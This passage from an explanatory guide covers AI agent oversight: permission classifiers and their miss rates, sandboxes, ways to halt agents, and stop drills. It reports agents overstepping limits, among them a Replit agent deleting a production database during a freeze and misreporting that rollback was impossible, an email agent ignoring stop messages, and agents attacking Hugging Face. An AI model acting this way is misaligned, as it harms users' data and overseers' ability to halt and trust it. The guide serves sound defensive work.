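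Auto mode's default rules block changes to the structure of live databases, such as the column deletion. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that attempted such a change on a production database. But the user can lift this block by asking for the exact action, and the engineer at the payments company may well have done so. Under the default rules, the user's consent is enough even though the column belongs to someone else. The `hard_deny` entry in the table is meant to prevent the user from lifting the block.

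User consent can't override a `hard_deny` entry, but the entry blocks an action only if the classifier model classifies the action as covered. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a centrally managed deny rule, which Claude Code applies before running the classifier.

The company should also check how its entries combine with other people's. An engineer's `allow` entry can override the company's `soft_deny` entry. If the company writes its own list of blocks without the marker `$defaults`, that list replaces Anthropic's built-in list instead of adding to it.

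Some evidence suggests that more context makes the classifier more accurate. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use.

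### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic published error rates for both stages when it introduced auto mode.

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

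The second stage clears most of the harmless actions that the first stage would have blocked, but it also clears some harmful ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, for example because the user had approved a similar one earlier.

The 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The difference between the first stage and the full system is five or six actions. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed. That could include most harm like the finance report case, where an action looks normal to everyone involved.

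The figures also describe an older version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has changed its rules. In the August experiment with paid testers, it missed 11 percent of the planted commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so comparing this rate with the earlier one doesn't show whether the classifier has improved. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found higher miss rates on deliberately ambiguous requests.

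### What a missed action costs

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how often agents attempt harmful actions. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful and that the March rates hold.

| Per 10,000 actions | First stage alone | Full system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (of 9,990) | 849 | 40 | 809 fewer |
| Harmful actions let through (of 10) | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 more |

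The full system makes about 810 fewer unnecessary blocks and lets through about one more harmful action. It is the better choice if letting one harmful action through is less bad than roughly 780 unnecessary blocks (809 fewer blocks divided by 1.04 more harmful actions).

A block usually does little harm, since the agent often finds another way to do the same thing. If each one wastes a minute of somebody's time, 780 blocks waste 13 hours. Restoring the fee code column from a backup would take about two hours, so the company should accept the extra miss to save time, unless the missed action could do something much worse, such as send every customer's payment records to a stranger.

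The rate of harmful actions is a guess, and it changes the answer a great deal.

| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Blocks saved | Extra misses | Blocks saved per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 0.1 | About 7,800 |
| 10 | 809 | 1.0 | About 780 |
| 100 | 802 | 10.4 | About 77 |

A company whose agents rarely attempt anything harmful gains most from the second stage. If its agents often exceed their instructions, the extra misses soon add up, and the company would probably do better to find out why they do this.

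The company can also use the full system for most work and write ask rules for the few actions where a miss would be very harmful. Claude Code then asks a person about those actions even in auto mode.

### Harm in flagged sessions

The error rates measure how the classifier handles single actions. Anthropic also compared whole sessions to see whether auto mode leads to less harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

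Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports a gap at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the safety systems may flag sessions in the two modes at different rates. Suppose people ran equal numbers of sessions in each mode and 10 in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 sessions under manual approval, including those 10, the share would be 6.3 percent. If they flagged 417 sessions in auto mode, including those 10, the share would be 2.4 percent, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so nobody can rule this out from the published figures.

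Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. If people instead used auto mode for long, difficult tasks, the comparison would understate its safety.

A model that grades a session only from its record can't detect harm that depends on facts outside that record. It might rate the deletion of an apparently unused column as routine, because the finance report that needs the column wouldn't fail until the end of the month. Even if it detected the damage, it could leave the session out of the count because the engineer had asked for the deletion. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades.

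The comparison is still useful evidence about unrequested damage that is visible in the session. It agrees with the experiment on planted commands, where people missed far more than the classifier did. But the comparison is too weak to show how much harm auto mode prevents.

### Automatic review in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox. The agent works freely inside it, and a request to do something outside it normally goes to the user. In the Auto-review setting, a separate agent decides whether to approve the request instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same.

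*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. Instead, the reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

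In a separate sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests to leave the sandbox. It also missed 9.7 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Anthropic's miss rate was higher, at 17 percent, but Anthropic used real actions, and OpenAI's synthetic cases may have been easier to recognise.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant results of tool calls as well as the commands. It can also look things up, though it seldom does. If the payments agent had found the finance report in a search and ignored it, this reviewer could have noticed. But it may also read hostile text that the classifier never receives.

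Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, has a similar feature, also called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that a classifier reviews only a small share of actions because allowlists or a sandbox already cover many commands. The classifier can open files before it decides, because whether a command such as `python script.py` is safe depends on what the script contains.

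Cursor built part of its classifier's test set from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, which it reduced to 6,122 labelled examples. It added synthetic cases for rare dangers such as reading secrets. In use, the classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. Cursor says some business customers previously had roughly 40 percent of their actions blocked. The figures show that the feature interrupts people less often, but Cursor doesn't publish how often the classifier misses actions it should block.

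| System | Measure of blocking | Published miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Codex, March 2026 | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Cursor | About 4% of reviewed actions | None |

The blocking figures aren't comparable across products, because each is a share of a different total. If a sandbox already handles the routine work, the reviewer receives a riskier mix of actions and may be right to block more of them. All three companies also measured their own systems. An organisation choosing a product could test all three on the same set of harmless and harmful actions from its own work, including some that only people who know the organisation would recognise as harmful.

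### The default settings

Automatic review quickly went from optional to the default. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 as a preview that Team plan customers had to turn on (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and Team plans. It is now the default on every plan for interactive use of Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists the same default as of 12 November. In late October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

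Claude Code still starts in manual mode when a script runs it without a person present, when developers run it through Anthropic's Agent SDK, and when an organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data. In the first two cases, it refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or the developer's own program approves it. Cursor's Auto-review is the default for new users, while Codex users turn on Auto-review in the settings, according to OpenAI's documentation.

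A company that never chose a setting may therefore have switched from human approval to automatic review when its staff updated their software. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off for everyone. They should at least check which mode their agents start in, because a person may no longer be approving every command, even if company policy requires it.

### Why some limits should stay fixed

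In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) is unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they don't always give the same answer. His main concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material that it reads. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules.

Cursor's engineers ran the same test cases repeatedly and found some that the classifier might allow six times and block four. They took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear, and rewriting the instructions made its answers more consistent.

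Even a consistent classifier with a low error rate will eventually miss something. If it misses 17 percent of harmful actions and each miss is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

or 84 percent. This may be acceptable if each miss costs an hour of repairs, but not if one could ruin the company. A database account without permission to change the live schema would refuse all ten attempts.

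Anthropic later commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its latest models in auto mode. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios 10 times each, and none succeeded. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent for new scenarios of the same kind. Willison, who by then preferred auto mode to constant approval requests, wanted more independent confirmation. He also wrote that the latest models' skill at getting through firewalls had made him keener to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

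Anthropic argues against relying on a sandbox alone because someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do, and work that requires access to a network or other systems weakens the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't check whether the actions it permits are appropriate. An agent allowed to send email can send the wrong one, and a fixed rule may not catch the mistake.

OpenAI largely agrees with Willison about guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to offer firm ones. They write that automatic review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning it gives up certainty to handle cases no fixed rule could describe. OpenAI says it runs Codex with Auto-review, a required sandbox and a list of permitted network destinations. It also advises companies with too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer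 to approve them.

The payments company can divide the work in the same way. It can give the agent a database account that can access only the test copy, and let the classifier decide on the shell commands and web requests that programming involves. The deletion from the live database would still go through the separate approval system. This fits Anthropic's advice, given when it announced the new default, that people should review high-stakes changes to live systems. The database owner might then receive only a few requests a week, and have time to read in each one which systems the agent could not search.

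## Keeping the power to stop the agent

The database owner can prevent the deletion of the fee code column by doing nothing, because the harness runs the command only after the owner approves it. But an agent that is already working continues until somebody stops it.

A halt needs someone who notices the problem, has the authority to stop the work and has a means that works. That person also has to be quick enough:

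time to notice + time to decide + time for the halt to take effect < time until the harm is done

Many databases delete a column in under a second, too fast for anyone to halt the command. People have a better chance of stopping harm that builds up gradually, such as when an agent deletes one column after another or works through a long list of customer emails.

### What each way of stopping leaves running

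| Means | What it stops | What it can leave running or in place |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the agent | Nothing, unless the model acts on it | The current tool call and everything after it |
| An interrupt in the harness | The agent's loop, and usually the current tool call | Commands that other systems have already received, and programs the agent started in the background |
| Ending the process | The harness and the programs that depend on it | Jobs on other machines, and other copies of the agent |
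| Withdrawing credentials | New access to one system, wherever the agent runs | The agent itself, open connections, and any other credentials it has |
| Undoing the changes | The effects, where a saved copy exists | The agent, if nobody has halted it, and whatever other people have seen or copied |

Sending the agent a message is the weakest way to stop it. The harness may hold the message until the current tool call ends. It then adds the message to the prompt as more text, which the model may not follow.

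An interrupt doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but cancelling a tool call doesn't always cancel work the agent has started on another system. If the agent has sent a database a command that takes ten minutes, the database may still finish it after the harness cancels the call. To stop the command, someone also has to end the database session.

Ending the agent's process can stop it when the interrupt doesn't work. Some companies run agents under software that restarts any program that stops, so whoever ends the process should check that it hasn't restarted. Ending the process may also leave work half done, such as a finance report that no longer matches the database.

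Withdrawing an agent's credentials is useful when nobody knows which machine it is running on, or when many copies are running. But a database may keep a connection open after someone changes the password, and many systems accept an access token until it expires. If the agent uses an engineer's password, withdrawing it also locks out the engineer, who may be needed to repair the damage. Giving each agent its own account avoids this.

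Undoing an agent's change doesn't take back information that people have already seen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for a pull request, and the model opened one on a public repository. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. Customer records exposed by an agent could spread in the same way.

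### Why an instruction in text is not a halt

Replit's product builds software from written descriptions. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that the agent had deleted data from the live database.

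The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr writes that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze, and that development and live use shared a single database, which the agent could change.

Repeating the instruction did not help. SaaStr reports eleven warnings, in capital letters, not to make changes during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) places the remark about eleven warnings, by SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, next to a complaint about a database of invented people, so it is unclear what he forbade eleven times. But The Register also quotes his post of 20 July, which says the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he complained that nobody could enforce one.

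Lemkin seems to have discovered the deletion when he returned to the project, too late to stop it. The agent wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. It therefore lacked organisational context about recovery as well as an enforced limit. Before a company needs to recover data, it should check what it can restore without relying on the agent's answer.

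Replit's main remedy was to separate the development and live databases and, by default, restrict the agent to the development one, rather than rely on written instructions. In the database tool that Replit now documents, the live database opens in read-only mode. Tom's Hardware took Masad's reply to mean that a code freeze would hold in future, but SaaStr doubted that a new planning mode, in which the agent discusses changes without making them, would enforce a freeze.

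In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. According to her posts, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails while she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer it was working on and end every process there.

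Willison reproduced Yue's screenshots on 23 February. In one message, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. One of the agent's commands, labelled the "nuclear option", would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue noticed in time to save some of her inbox. She had the right to stop the agent, but from her phone she could only send it messages.

Yue thinks her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to make room, and that this removed her original instruction. The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes replies in which she said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand and had not worked out whether she had missed one, so the cause is uncertain.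 Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting emails, but it could not by itself explain why her new messages failed to stop it.

Afterwards, the agent saved Yue's instruction in its memory file as a "hard rule". This might make a repeat less likely, but it gives her no new way to stop the agent. A login that let the agent read her email but not delete it would have protected the inbox even if the agent had lost every instruction.

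People often need to halt an agent because it isn't following instructions, so the halt can't depend on the agent obeying an instruction to stop. This remains true even though models may become better at following instructions. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training for this helped.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading failure that predates AI agents shows how much money a firm can lose when people are slow to stop its software. The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated Knight Capital, a brokerage firm whose software sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

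In late July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out orders. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch for that function, so when certain orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they turned the old function on. It was supposed to stop trading once it had filled each customer's order, but it didn't, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not retested the function.

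Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. By the time the firm stopped it, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to notice the problem. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but the monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

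Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With such guidance, staff could have disconnected the system before looking for the cause.

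An automatic limit would have acted faster than even a quick person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading. The unwanted purchases and short sales came to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. If they built up evenly in that account, they would have passed the limit in about one second.

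Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Knight's software followed fixed rules and worked much faster than an agent that stops to query a model before each action. But an agent can write a script that runs just as fast, and interrupting the agent may not stop the script.

### Automatic halts and false alarms

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent continue after a single block, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and hands control to a person. In August 2026, Anthropic described this as a return to manual approval. If no person is present because a script started the agent, the harness ends the process.

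Stopping everything at the first block would be simpler, but false alarms would make it expensive. At the March false positive rate of 0.4 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 250 harmless actions is

1 − 0.996²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.63

if the errors are independent. About 63 of every 100 such sessions would stop for no good reason, perhaps after hours of work. Under Anthropic's rule, a false alarm usually costs one retry. A session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false alarms on average, so that limit matters mainly for agents that run for a very long time. Real errors are less evenly spread, because a classifier that misunderstands a task may block several necessary actions in succession.

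Letting the agent continue also has a cost. Suppose an agent has misunderstood its task and attempts one harmful action after another, and the classifier has an 83 percent chance of blocking each. If the first block ended the session, the chance of any harmful action getting through would be 17 percent. If the session ends only after three blocks in a row, the chance is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43

or 43 percent. An agent that changes course after its first block would do less harm than this.

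OpenAI's monitor for long-running models tracks the whole sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

| Response to an alarm | Cost if the alarm is false | Weakness if the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action and continue | One retry | The agent can make other mistakes |
| Pause the session | The wait for a person to look | Programs already running elsewhere may continue |
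| End the process | A restart, and any unsaved work | The same, and the work may be half finished |

The payments company can match its response to what set off the alarm. A blocked web request might need only a retry, but an attempt to use the engineer's password should pause the session, because it suggests that the agent is ignoring the limits of its task. If the agent tries to turn off the audit log, the company could end the process and withdraw the agent's credentials.

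In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 pods (units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person watching the session would have had very little time to interrupt. An agent that has misjudged a situation this badly may make a related mistake next, so it would be reasonable to pause it even after its commands are blocked.

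### Noticing too late

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. Its agents had also accessed a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June, but OpenAI didn't learn of this until August, at least six weeks later. In both cases, by the time OpenAI learned what its agents had done, stopping them could prevent only further harm.

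There may have been earlier opportunities to stop the agents. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that researchers found warning signs from two months before the attack, and that OpenAI has acknowledged it should have responded faster to some early signs of unauthorised behaviour. As with the emails at Knight, warnings help only if somebody has the job of acting on them.

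OpenAI did notice problems with another model while it could still limit them. It had given some employees monitored access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model did unwanted things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, so the company paused all internal access. It then built new tests from these failures, trained the model to keep to instructions over long runs, gave users a clearer view of their sessions, and added the monitor that can pause a session.

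Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that it judged all the missed ones low in severity, but it gives no counts. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on a pod. This did no damage only because the command happened to time out before it took effect.

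OpenAI published this account on 20 July and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That statement is only as reliable as the company's ability to notice problems. On the same day, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier to its own agents.

Pausing access for everyone was easier because only a limited group was using the model. If a finance department depends on an agent to pay salaries, people may hesitate to stop it on payday. The company therefore needs another way to do the work while the agent is off.

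### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act requires some of these powers for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor how they work, decide not to use them, and disregard, override or reverse their output. These people must also be able to interrupt a system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act requires these measures as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

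Some simple stop buttons would not leave an agent in a "safe state". If an agent has changed half of the salaries in a payroll run, stopping it immediately could leave some employees with the wrong pay. A safer procedure would hold all the transfers until someone had checked them.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. An agent that only maintains a payments database would probably not count as high-risk, but the company has the same practical reasons to be able to stop it.

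### Watching or approving

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and it opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. Part of its evidence is that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often.

The Decoder is more sceptical about the same figures, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The figures don't show whether watching agents is effective, because the study counts interruptions but doesn't record whether they came before any harm.

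Anthropic also found that people were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Its model estimated these shares and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

Watching agents instead of approving every action lets an engineer oversee more of them, but harm can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose an engineer needs 20 seconds to judge an action, and each agent takes one action a minute. The engineer can approve every action for up to three agents. If the engineer instead looks at each agent in turn for 20 seconds, they can watch 30, but they return to each one only every ten minutes. An agent that starts doing harm could therefore take about ten actions before anyone looks. With 60 agents, it could take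 about 20.

Watching the agent suits work on a separate code branch, where ten wrong edits are easy to reverse. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In other fields, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, and a single irreversible action can do all its damage between two checks.

An organisation can require approval for irreversible actions and monitor the rest. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8 percent of tool calls on the company's public service as irreversible, which would mean about eight approvals per thousand actions. But the model classified each call using only the context available to it. The organisation should use its own knowledge of its systems to decide which actions need approval, which might produce a longer list.

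### A stop drill for the payments database

Nobody can interrupt the deletion of a single column, so the payments company has to add a delay before it. The approval system could wait ten minutes after the database owner approves, so that the owner or the finance analyst can still cancel. Better still, the company could rename the column first and delete it only after the next monthly report has run. If the report fails, the data is still there and the owner can change the name back in seconds.

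The drill covers a different danger, an agent that works through a list of deletions. The company runs it on its test copy with a scripted agent, so it doesn't depend on a model misbehaving. The agent deletes one column a minute from a list of 30, and `fee_code` is the twelfth. Staff know that drills happen, but not when.

1. Start the deletions while the database owner is away, and time how long it takes someone to notice.
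2. Record who decides to stop the agent, and whether they had to ask anyone.
3. Send the agent a message, which it ignores. Then interrupt it, end its process and block its account, and record what is still running after each step.
4. End any open database sessions, then watch for ten minutes to make sure that the deletions have stopped.
5. Restore the columns from the previous night's backup, run the finance report and compare its totals.

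The following results are invented.

| | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time to decide | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time for the halt to take effect | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Columns deleted | 14 | 3 |
| `fee_code` | Deleted | Intact |

In the first drill, an engineer noticed the missing columns but spent five minutes looking for someone who could authorise a stop. Interrupting the agent and ending its process then failed to stop a background script, which kept deleting columns until the engineer ended the script's database session.

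Before the second drill, the company sets up an alert for every schema change and lets the engineer on call stop any agent without asking permission. It also prepares a single command that blocks the agent's account and ends its open sessions. A needless stop would waste a few minutes, so the company makes clear that nobody will be blamed for one.

Restoring the columns in the first drill took three hours and ten minutes, although the estimate in the approval request was about two hours. The company corrects the restore time in its requests because the database owner relies on it when deciding whether to approve a deletion.
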